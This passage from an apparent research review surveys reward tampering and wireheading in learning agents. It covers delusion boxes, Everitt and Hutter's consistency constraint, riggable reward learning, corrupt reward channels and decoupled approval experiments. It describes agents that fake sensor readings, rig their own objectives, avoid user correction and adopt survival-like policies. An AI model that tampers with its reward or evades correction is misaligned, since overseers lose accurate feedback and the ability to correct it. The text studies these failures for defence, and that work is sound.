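For a robot that averages 0.8 by honest work, the threshold is about 0.83, but this is an upper limit and the agent may switch sooner.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents, none of which maximises a reward. One has a goal defined by what it observes, and it can make the box display the observations that count as reaching the goal. Another tries to predict its next observation, and it can make the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Both use the box, so removing the reward signal does not prevent this behaviour if success still consists in observing certain things. The last agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It does not keep using the box, because observations it has written itself give it no information about the world outside.

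This knowledge-seeking agent only partly resembles a latent-objective maximiser, which values knowledge because it leads to better choices. Ring and Orseau suggested that an agent of this kind might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. John Aslanides later tested several knowledge-seeking agents in a simulated maze. Those that sought unpredictable observations got stuck at a source of random noise, while one that sought information about the maze explored normally.

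A signal maximiser with a delusion box may still have reason to act. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can alter the agent's own program. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the agent can lose reward only if something changes the program that keeps the box running. They argue that, in a simplified case, this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They compare its use of the box to drug use, except that the agent can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations intact, so it can still reason and watch for threats.

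The maze experiments come from *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a set of browser demonstrations. They use small approximations of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In the wireheading demonstration, the agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its sensors so that every reading becomes the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, around 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores normally until the second tile is within six steps, then abandons its search and heads straight for that tile. Once it has altered its sensors, every action brings the same enormous reading, and the agent stops doing anything useful.

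Aslanides presents this as an illustration of something almost true by definition of a reward-maximising agent, and the result should not count for more than that. The prize was 10¹⁶, so no plausible honest reward could have kept the agent away. The demonstration also lacks a comparison with a latent-objective maximiser in the same maze.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked while they lost touch with the real world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare this choice to the difference between a reinforcement learning agent and a *utility agent*, their term for Hibbard's design, which scores states of the world. They say that the reinforcement learning agent would enter the machine and the utility agent would not. The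 reason is visible in what each maximises when it chooses an action a:

reinforcement learning agent: Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

utility agent: Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and P(r | s) is the probability of reading r in that state. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess can raise the first sum by making its sensor always report a win. The second sum does not include r, so the utility agent has to win the game. The same is true of a latent-objective maximiser, except that it averages over several candidates for u.

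The comparison is imperfect because someone inside Nozick's machine believes the experiences are real, while Ring and Orseau's signal maximiser can know exactly what it has done and continue anyway. But both agents in Everitt and Hutter's version decide before they enter, using their present beliefs about what the machine does. If those beliefs are wrong, an agent can make a serious mistake even when it isn't tempted to wirehead. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

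### What evidence is worth

A latent-objective maximiser can also lose by tampering, because it needs accurate readings to choose well. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, study a simpler way to lose evidence, in which a reading is either correct or missing. In their *monitored Markov decision process*, the agent's task is to maximise the reward the environment produces, including any it cannot see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The readings stop, but the task stays the same.

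Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see a coin's value only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that already knows the values should walk to the large coin without pressing the button, but one that doesn't know them has to press it at some point. Many exploration methods assume that untried options are excellent until an observed reward shows otherwise. In this corridor, an agent using such a method keeps taking the small coin, because it is closer and the agent never observes a reward that would correct the assumption. Parisi and colleagues' method regularly sends the agent to whatever it has tried least, even if that looks like a bad move, and they prove that it converges on the best policy.

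A signal maximiser that counts a missing reading as zero may request a reading even when it expects to learn nothing from it. Suppose an office robot can call the manager to watch it clean, with a penalty of 0.1 per call, and the manager then sends a reading of 0.8. The signal maximiser calls every time, because it nets 0.7 by calling and zero otherwise. The latent-objective maximiser calls only when it expects the information to be worth more than the 0.1 penalty.

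We can calculate the value of a set of readings. Suppose the robot must decide whether to use a new floor polish, which might protect the floor or ruin it. Leaving the floor alone has a value of 0. Using the polish has a value of θ, and the robot's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Without more evidence, both options have an expected value of 0.

Now let the robot try the polish on four patches too small to matter. Each reading is θ plus an independent error with variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new estimate of θ will be four fifths of the average reading. Before the test, the robot does not know what this estimate m will be, but it can work out that m follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.8. It will use the polish if m is positive and leave the floor alone otherwise, so it expects to gain

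E[max(0, m)] = √0.8 / √(2π) ≈ 0.36.

Knowing θ exactly would be worth about 0.40, so four noisy readings provide most of the possible benefit. The first is worth 0.28, and the fourth adds about 0.01.

If the robot tapes over the sensor so that it always reads 1, the four readings have the same probability under every value of θ. The robot's belief therefore does not change, and the expected gain is 0. Tampering lowers the expected gain by 0.36, or by 36 if the choice of polish affects the next hundred steps equally and the robot does not discount. A signal maximiser would count the same tape as a gain, because four untampered readings add up to 0 on average and four tampered ones add up to 4.

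The latent-objective maximiser would accept the loss of 0.36 to gain something worth more. If parking in front of the sensor were the only way to stop a leak that would do 0.5 worth of damage, the robot would block the sensor and give up the test.

The agent also loses less by tampering with the sensor as it learns more about θ. Once the robot is certain of θ, or has no decision left that depends on it, further readings cannot improve its choices. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the sensor alone only while it still has a use for the readings. At the end of a shift, when the floor is clean and there is nothing left to decide, a latent-objective maximiser is indifferent to putting tape over its camera. It would not do so if the only difference were the effort of fetching the tape, but it would if covering the lens brought even a small net benefit.

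## Does treating reward as evidence remove the incentive to wirehead?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward tampering as the rational solution for an agent that maximises reward. A latent-objective maximiser, however, maximises something other than reward. In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, de Font-Reaulx suggested that such an agent may have no incentive to wirehead, because tampering with a signal it isn't optimising would only add noise. De Font-Reaulx made the claim more firmly in the 2026 talk, arguing that a rational agent of this kind doesn't wirehead because it would be deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target.

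This argument assumes that the agent knows a manufactured reading is worthless as evidence. But an agent interprets readings through its observation model, and a designer can easily write a model that omits tampering.

The omission matters because a learning agent has to plan around its future beliefs. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to someone whose location it doesn't know, but can learn by giving up a little utility. If the drone judged learning the location by its current utility function, it would see no benefit, because all destinations look equally good. It has to use the utility function it will have after it learns the location. The post concludes that ordinary wireheading is still impossible, because the update is abstract, not physical. However, the update depends on readings that the agent can physically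 interfere with.

### Taking every reading at face value

Everitt and Hutter designed an agent that learns its objective from reward, an approach they call *value reinforcement learning*. They found that the simplest version wireheads exactly as a signal maximiser does.

In their model the agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. A principal, who could be a chess referee, looks at the state and issues an *inner reward* ř = u*(s), where u* is the latent objective. The agent never sees ř. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensor, which they represent by a *delusion function* d_s, and the agent observes

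r = d_s(ř).

A working sensor passes the inner reward on unchanged. A sensor that the agent has fixed at 1 returns 1 whatever the referee decided.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution B covers what will happen and what the agent will see. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of reading r in s. B(r | s) depends on the sensor's condition, so if s includes a sensor fixed at 1, B(1 | s) = 1. The distribution C covers the objective and assigns a prior probability C(u) to each candidate utility function u.

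If the agent could see the inner reward, it could rule out every candidate that assigns the state a different value. Since it sees only r, the simplest method is to use r in place of ř:

C(u | s, r) = C(u)/C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise.

Here C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the candidates that assign the value r to state s. This observation model has no term for the sensor's condition, so it treats every reading as accurate.

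The agent then scores each action by the worth it expects to assign to the result after seeing the reading:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s),

summed over all states, readings and candidates. For a given state and reading, the only surviving candidates are those with u(s) = r. They all assign the state the value r, so their average is also r, and the formula becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r.

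This formula is the same as the signal maximiser's, so the agent ranks actions exactly as if it cared only about the reading, even though it has a latent objective, a prior over that objective and a rule for learning about it.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess player that can steer the game to a neutral position or to a loss, and can set its sensor however it likes. It considers two candidate objectives:

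| Candidate | Prior probability | Worth of neutral position | Worth of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The true objective is u₁. Suppose the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor always read 1. In a lost position, only u₂ predicts a reading of 1, so the agent becomes certain that u₂ is correct and values the loss at 1. A neutral position with a working sensor is worth 0 under both objectives, so the agent prefers to lose and tamper, even though that outcome is worth −1 under u₁.

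### The consistency constraint

Before it acts, the agent already has the information it needs to notice the problem. B gives a reading of 1 after the tampered loss a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3, the prior probability that losing is good. Everitt and Hutter turn this disagreement into a rule. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reading r and every state s that the action might lead to. The tampered loss breaks this rule. They assume that B and C agree whenever the sensor works, so honest actions satisfy it.

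Under this constraint, the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about the objective in a particular direction. The average of its later beliefs, weighted by how likely each reading is, equals the prior:

Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = C(u).

Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make someone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like someone opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

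Substituting this average into the agent's value formula gives the no-wireheading theorem. For every permitted action,

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The score no longer depends on the reading. In the chess example, an honest loss now scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the neutral position scores 0, so the agent avoids losing.

If the agent maximised this last formula from the start, without any constraint, it would have a slightly different objective after each reading. Everitt and Hutter point out that at each step it would then have a reason to stop itself from learning, so that its later actions would still serve its present objective. Their constrained agent has no such reason, because it judges actions by its future beliefs, as the sandwich drone does.

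A small simulation also tested the constraint. Its 20 states combined five situations with four sensor conditions: working, sign reversed, fixed at −3 and fixed at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were 10 candidate utility functions. Each agent could move directly to any state. The signal maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent was permitted only actions that led to states with a working sensor.

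The constrained agent obtained matching beliefs by working backwards from B. In a state where the sensor is known to work, the probability of each reading constrains the candidates' prior probabilities, and enough such states determine those priors completely. Two well-chosen states were enough for all 10 candidates. This reasonably demonstrates that the method can work, but the designers knew in which states the sensor worked and had included the right kinds of objective among the candidates.

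The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter left open whether it extends to longer sequences and how far B and C can differ before the protection fails. The constraint also permits some harmless tampering. For example, in the neutral position, a sensor fixed at 0 gives the reading that both candidates predict. The agent gains nothing by fixing the sensor there, but the theorem doesn't rule out its doing so by accident.

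### Using one model for both jobs

The theorem depends on the constraint, since the unconstrained agent also treated reward as evidence and still wireheaded. Its mistake was to predict readings with one model, B, and interpret them with another, C. It used B to predict a reading of 1 from the sensor, which was fixed at 1, but used C to interpret that reading as a message from the referee.

An agent that uses the same model for both jobs does not need the constraint. If it knows that the sensor is fixed, it knows the reading will be 1 under either candidate. The reading therefore leaves the probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3, and the tampered loss scores −1/3. In general, if one probability model covers the objective, the state and the reading, and the agent's actions can't change the objective, then the agent's average later belief always equals its present belief.

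Everitt and Hutter write that an agent with a correct model of how its sensor turns inner reward into observed reward could maximise expected inner reward directly, which would probably solve the wireheading problem. But they fear that such a model would be too hard to specify in most settings. Specifying it would be much harder than checking whether two probabilities match, because the designer would have to identify sensor tampering in the agent's internal description of the world, which may be as hard to read as a neural network.

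De Font-Reaulx's argument is therefore correct for an agent whose observation model accounts for the kinds of tampering it can carry out. An agent with a mistaken model may also have no incentive to tamper at first, provided it uses the model consistently. If it believes a taped sensor works normally, it expects accurate readings and sees no advantage in the tape. But if it covers the sensor by accident and receives a string of ones, it will take them as evidence that covering sensors is worthwhile.

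Some candidate objectives can also bring the incentive back. Everitt and Hutter consider a utility function that values a state by its observed reward, including the effect of any tampering. An agent that gives this candidate enough weight has a reason to tamper even if its observation model is perfect, because it thinks the observed reward may be what matters. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that no observation can refute this hypothesis. An agent that receives a large reward for improving the world may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied its designers. Everitt and Hutter thought such a candidate might start with too little weight to matter, and proved that the designer can prevent this problem by excluding it and others like it.

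### Choosing which objective to learn

The chess player tampered so that it would learn an easier objective. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* argues that agents which learn their values are particularly vulnerable to this kind of tampering. In its example, a program controls access to the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter. It checks whether they are entitled by asking for a password, so it can get more reward by telling them the password beforehand.

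Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when an agent can steer its own learning in this way. They imagine a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks a parent which to choose. The first answer decides which career the child should pursue. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

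Suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career the child ends up with:

| Child asks | Score if judged as a banker | Score if judged as a doctor | Career learned | Score the child plans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either standard, but the child's choice of whom to ask also determines the standard, so it asks the mother and scores 9. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. They prove that the reward functions in any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent wastes reward in this way, giving it up with certainty by every standard it might learn.

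A stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent only learns those facts. If the parents always agree and the child does not know what they think, asking either of them reveals an answer that was already settled, so the child can choose when to learn it but cannot change it.

An uninfluenceable process can't be rigged, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess player who is assigned a side by coin toss and earns reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the player can reverse the reward so that they earn it for losing instead. With or without the reversal, there is a 50 per cent chance that the player will earn reward for a win by White, so the average reward function stays the same. The player still prefers the reversal because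 losing at chess on purpose is easier than winning.

Like a reward signal, a parent's answer about which career is right can either define the right career or be evidence about it. If it defines the right career, the child can change its objective by choosing which parent to ask. If it is only evidence, a child who already knows what both parents will say learns nothing by asking. An agent that treats its reward as evidence of a hidden objective can therefore still rig the process of learning that objective if it treats some other signal as defining it.

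In a simulation of the career example, Armstrong and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning on a small grid. Money lay one step north, a stethoscope lay one step south, and each step cost 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking them. Without asking, it gave each career a 50 per cent chance of being right, so it took the money for an expected score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged as a doctor, it scored −0.1, whereas walking straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

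Their remedy is to define the objective by what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed policy. They compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to follow the reward function written an hour ago cannot influence it, but an agent told to follow the one that will be there in an hour can write its own. An agent told to follow the one that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

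Armstrong and colleagues say that a process that people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the remedy requires designers to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. People's preferences may also change without the agent's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) therefore calls reward uninfluenceable if, under every policy, it changes in the same way as it would if the system did nothing. It also notes that an agent optimising a single fixed reward function can still have an incentive to change a person's reward function into a different one.

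### Tampering with the program and tampering with its input

The office robot could raise its readings by rewriting the program that counts clean tiles or by taping over the camera that sends the program images. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls rewriting the program *reward-function tampering*, a term that also covers manipulating the human feedback that trains or updates the program. It calls covering the camera *input tampering*. The paper shows that a design can remove the incentive for one kind of tampering and leave the incentive for the other in place.

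They analyse each design with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to something it counts as success. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the variable's effect on success might be zero or harmful. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rule to analyse the short-sighted agents in *MONA*. When such an agent chooses an action, the paths run only through the state and rewards of the present step, whereas an ordinary agent's paths also run through every later step.

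The main example in Everitt and colleagues is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and 1. The best policy depends on how the agent judges success:

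| Standard of success | Remaining incentive to influence the program or feedback | Best policy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from whatever program is installed later | Make the program pay more | Set both rewards to 1 and collect everything |
| Program installed now, taking later changes into account | Preserve the program | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Program installed now, ignoring later changes | None | Accept the correction and collect diamonds |
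| The user's intended reward function, which is hidden | Get more informative feedback | Visit the user, then collect diamonds |
| Program that would exist if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Learn more about that program | Predict the correction and collect diamonds |

The designs in the last two rows are uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. The agent that learns the intended function directly, a latent-objective maximiser, cannot change its objective, so its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

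The direct learner still depends on its observation model, which describes how feedback relates to the intended function. The designer has to supply this model because the agent never observes the intended function or the rewards that function assigns, so it cannot learn the relationship from data alone. Designers often assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the task, but this assumption is not a reliable guide to interpreting feedback that the agent has corrupted. The safe-policy design avoids the problem if the agent can learn from experience how users update programs, and if users would update them in the same way under the safe policy.

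The results in the table assume that the program or feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the program, for example, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The proofs for most of the designs also assume that the program or feedback reveals nothing else useful about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction just to see how the user reacts.

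### Pursuing the current reward function

The designs in the second and third rows of the table use *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. The agent predicts the states each plan will lead to and scores them with its current reward program. Suppose the office robot considers replacing its tile counter with a program that always returns 1. Its current counter would still score a floor with three dirty tiles at 0.7, so the robot would gain nothing from the replacement. Hibbard gives a similar reason for avoiding methamphetamine, because addiction would change Hibbard's motives and harm the health and relationships that Hibbard values now.

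The current program defines success for such an agent. The agent isn't a signal maximiser, because it doesn't count the readings that a future program will produce. It isn't a latent-objective maximiser either, because it has no doubt that the current program is right. If the program rewards rocks, the agent collects rocks and doesn't treat an unexpected reading as evidence that diamonds might be better. An agent can therefore lose the incentive for reward-function tampering without treating reward as evidence.

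The version in the table that takes later changes to its program into account predicts that a corrected program would make it remove the rocks it has gathered, so it avoids the user. The other version plans as though its present program will choose all its future actions. It has no reason to prevent the correction, and it collects diamonds afterwards. But it can't prepare for a correction, whereas a latent-objective maximiser can plan for several objectives that may turn out to be right.

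Current-reward-function optimisation also leaves an incentive to tamper with what the camera sees. If the office robot predicts what its camera will show after it applies the tape, its current tile counter will give the blank image a score of 1. To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues follow Hibbard's proposal and apply the reward program to the agent's beliefs about the world. The robot believes that the floor under the tape is still dirty, so applying the tape doesn't increase its reward. However, the program must read those beliefs correctly. If further training changes how the agent represents them, the same program might start to reward the opposite behaviour.

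They conclude that most of the solutions either judge the future by the present version of something the agent could change, or make success depend on a hidden quantity that the agent cannot change. Using the present version can make an agent's aims inconsistent over time. Hidden quantities are harder to specify and take more computation to optimise. The two approaches can be combined. An agent could learn a hidden objective while ignoring possible changes to its learning process, so that the user could still replace that process if it went wrong.

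### Trying it with learning algorithms

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned current-reward-function optimisation into a practical training method. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's current estimates of reward and long-run value. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

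If these estimates are always within ε of the true return, an accepted experience can make the trained copy at most 2ε worse than the other. The worst case occurs when the estimate is ε too high for the trained copy and ε too low for the other, so the guarantee weakens as the estimates become less accurate.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10, although rocks remain undesirable. The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the faulty rewards. In all seven tasks, the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

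The method needs some early experience without reward hacking. Without that experience, the agent did no better than the ordinary learner. In a box-moving task, 300 training steps in a safe version of the environment were enough in all ten runs. Much of the protection came from what the agent learned at this stage. When the researchers removed the check and froze the early reward model, the agent still matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

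In another gridworld, an agent waters tomatoes but can step into a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method worked only when the researchers gave the agent a model of the environment that tracked the real tomatoes. As the causal diagrams predict, judging plans by present values does not protect an agent that predicts only what it will see.

This agent screens out bad rewards without an observation model. It rejects an experience because of where learning from it would lead, not because the reward reading is unreliable, so it might discard an accurate correction that conflicts with what it has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor starting estimate can entrench bad preferences.

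Removing an incentive also does not guarantee that a trained agent will behave well, because a learning algorithm may not find the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three internal needs that grew over time, and they earned extra reward for reducing them. Some agents could also press a button that reset all three needs to zero.

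The extra reward for an episode equals the initial level of need minus the final level, so it can never exceed the initial level of 0.75, with or without discounting. Metoyer calculated that, in all 200 sampled layouts, an agent with the button could get a return of at least 1.46 by completing the task. The best policies pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal. Yet agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

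The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so the button seems to have hindered them from learning the task more than it led them to learn a plan to tamper. In a further test, Metoyer penalised the agents 0.1 for each press, and they learned the task in every run.

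## Can an agent learn its objective from a signal that may be corrupt?

An agent with a correct observation model can disregard a taped-over camera because the model accounts for the tape's effect on the readings. Without such a model, the agent has to work out which readings are wrong, possibly from the readings alone. Everitt and colleagues studied this problem in their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, which also introduced the RL agent and the CR agent. They found that an agent that uses reward only as evidence can do as badly as one that maximises it, even if very few states give false readings.

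### True reward and observed reward

In their model, the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each state s has its own corruption function C_s:

R_observed(s) = C_s(R_true(s)).

C_s leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works and turns every reward into 1 in the house robot's shower. The model also covers badly chosen rewards. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. If the true reward is for racing well, the corruption function raises the observed reward for circling.

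The agent always knows which state it is in, and a given state distorts rewards the same way every time. But the agent doesn't know which of its candidate worlds is real. Regret here is the true reward it misses because of this uncertainty, and its *worst-case regret* is the largest regret it would have in any candidate world.

### Mirror-image worlds

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

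The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a state is truly worth R_true(s) in the first world, it is worth 1 − R_true(s) in the mirror world. The corruption function there first flips the reward back and then distorts it as before, so the observed reward is

C_s(1 − (1 − R_true(s))) = C_s(R_true(s)).

The readings are the same in both worlds, so no agent can tell the two apart.

Suppose the house robot can either bake cakes in the kitchen or stand in the shower, and it gets a reading of 1 in both places. In one possible world, baking is truly worth 1 and showering 0. In another, these values are reversed. A robot that spends a share p of its time in the kitchen earns p per step in the first world and 1 − p in the second. It minimizes its worst-case loss by dividing its time equally, which loses half a point per step in each world. A robot that always stays in one place loses a whole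 point per step in one of the worlds.

The same argument works in general. Over t steps, any policy's total true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. If the best possible total in the first world is M and the worst is m, the best in the mirror world is t − m. The policy's two regrets therefore add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2.

This theorem applies to every agent, whatever it maximises. An agent that starts out confident in its sensor will do well if the sensor is accurate, but it can never confirm that accuracy from the readings. To improve the agent's worst-case performance, the designer has to assume something about how observed and true rewards are related.

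### Why the evidential agent can fail too

Everitt and colleagues next make several assumptions that should help the agent. The designers can guarantee that certain states are safe, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state. High rewards are also common, so that, for example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

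Even so, for some classes of worlds, both agents' worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

A robot is in a house with ten rooms, all risky, of which at most two are corrupt. It visits every room and gets the readings 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A signal maximiser then settles in the room with the reading of 1. A latent-objective maximiser that thinks corruption is rare also settles there, because that room probably has the highest true reward. But the same readings could come from a house where the readings of the best and worst rooms are swapped, so that the room with the reading of 1 is truly worth 0.1. In that house, both robots earn 0.1 per step when they could earn 1, a loss of 0.9, or 1 − 1/10. With a hundred rooms, the loss could be 0.99.

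A robot with different initial beliefs might prefer the room with a reading of 0.7. That robot would also do badly in a house where its favourite room is nearly worthless and the room with the lowest reading is the best.

In this example, the latent-objective maximiser is mistaken about the facts and will never get the data to correct its mistake. It is not trying to inflate its readings. Everitt and colleagues observe that such an agent typically comes to prefer the reading it considers the best sign of high true reward, and then seeks out that reading. They conclude that agents that use reward as evidence are "not fail-safe solutions" to reward corruption.

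However, the theorem is about the worst case. Averaged over its own beliefs, the latent-objective maximiser gets more true reward than any other agent, by definition. It does badly only if the real world is one it considered unlikely. The house robot that was 90 per cent sure the shower's reading was false avoided the shower because it had information about showers from another source. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer knows exactly how observed and true rewards are related, because the designer can then calculate the true reward and use that instead.

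Still, the bad worlds are plausible. In both the boat race and the shower, the false readings are the highest available, so an agent looking for high reward will go where they occur.

### Checking a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If being in the shower inflates the reading, the agent has no reading taken elsewhere to check it against. But the robot might also ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives a reading for a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. They assume that a corrupt state may distort any reading the agent takes while it is there, but not readings about that state taken elsewhere.

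Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In this table, each pair lists the first state's reward, then the second's, and a question mark means the agent gets no reading.

| Feedback | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
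| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

The agent can rule out any answer that would require both states to have given false readings. With decoupled feedback, this leaves only (0, 1). With ordinary feedback, it excludes only (1, 0), so the agent can't tell whether both readings are right, the first state is really worth 1, or the second is really worth 0.

For larger problems, Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt, observing from five states is enough, because at least three of the readings are correct and agree with each other.

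Under these conditions, the latent-objective maximiser's regret per step falls to zero over time. The same information would not correct a signal maximiser, which could identify the shower as worthless and still go there for the readings. Cross-checking therefore gives the evidential design an advantage that it lacked in the ten-room house.

Ordinary reward meets the conditions only if there is no corruption at all. Stories about good and bad behaviour meet them more easily, because they can describe almost any state and an agent can receive them almost anywhere. Human evaluation does too, because a person can evaluate a situation carefully while the agent is back in a safe laboratory. Learning from a human's choices is a borderline case, since a choice mostly reveals the worth of states a few steps away.

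The vote also depends on the errors being caused by the place where the agent takes the reading. A supervisor who is wrong about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so more observers will not help. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistaken supervisors probably need a different analysis.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method for training neural networks. The feedback is a person's approval of an action. This approval already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

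At every step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It performs one and asks for approval of the other, and it learns only from the answer. Tampering may add some amount to the answer, but Uesato and colleagues assume that the amount doesn't depend on which action the agent asked about.

Suppose a person rates sweeping 1 and hitting the sensor 0, but hitting the sensor adds 10 to whatever feedback the robot receives. The robot currently chooses each action half the time. If it asks about the action it performs, sweeping gets 1 and hitting gets 10, so it learns to hit the sensor. If it chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it performs, the feedback on sweeping is 1 when the robot sweeps and 11 when it hits the sensor, which averages 6. The feedback on hitting is 0 or 10, which averages 5. Sweeping still averages 1 more than hitting, the same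 difference as without tampering.

The proof for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, uses the same independence. Let k be the action the agent asks about, d(k) its true approval and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update is proportional to

E[(d(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = E[d(k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

Here ∇log π(k) is the direction in which to adjust the network to make k more likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, this direction averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The last term therefore disappears, leaving the update that the agent would get from honest feedback.

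Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing them. The task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and collect a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
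|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better decoupled agent matched that rate, but approval alone accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents that received ordinary approval did not seek out the blocks, though they would grab one if they came across it while collecting apples.

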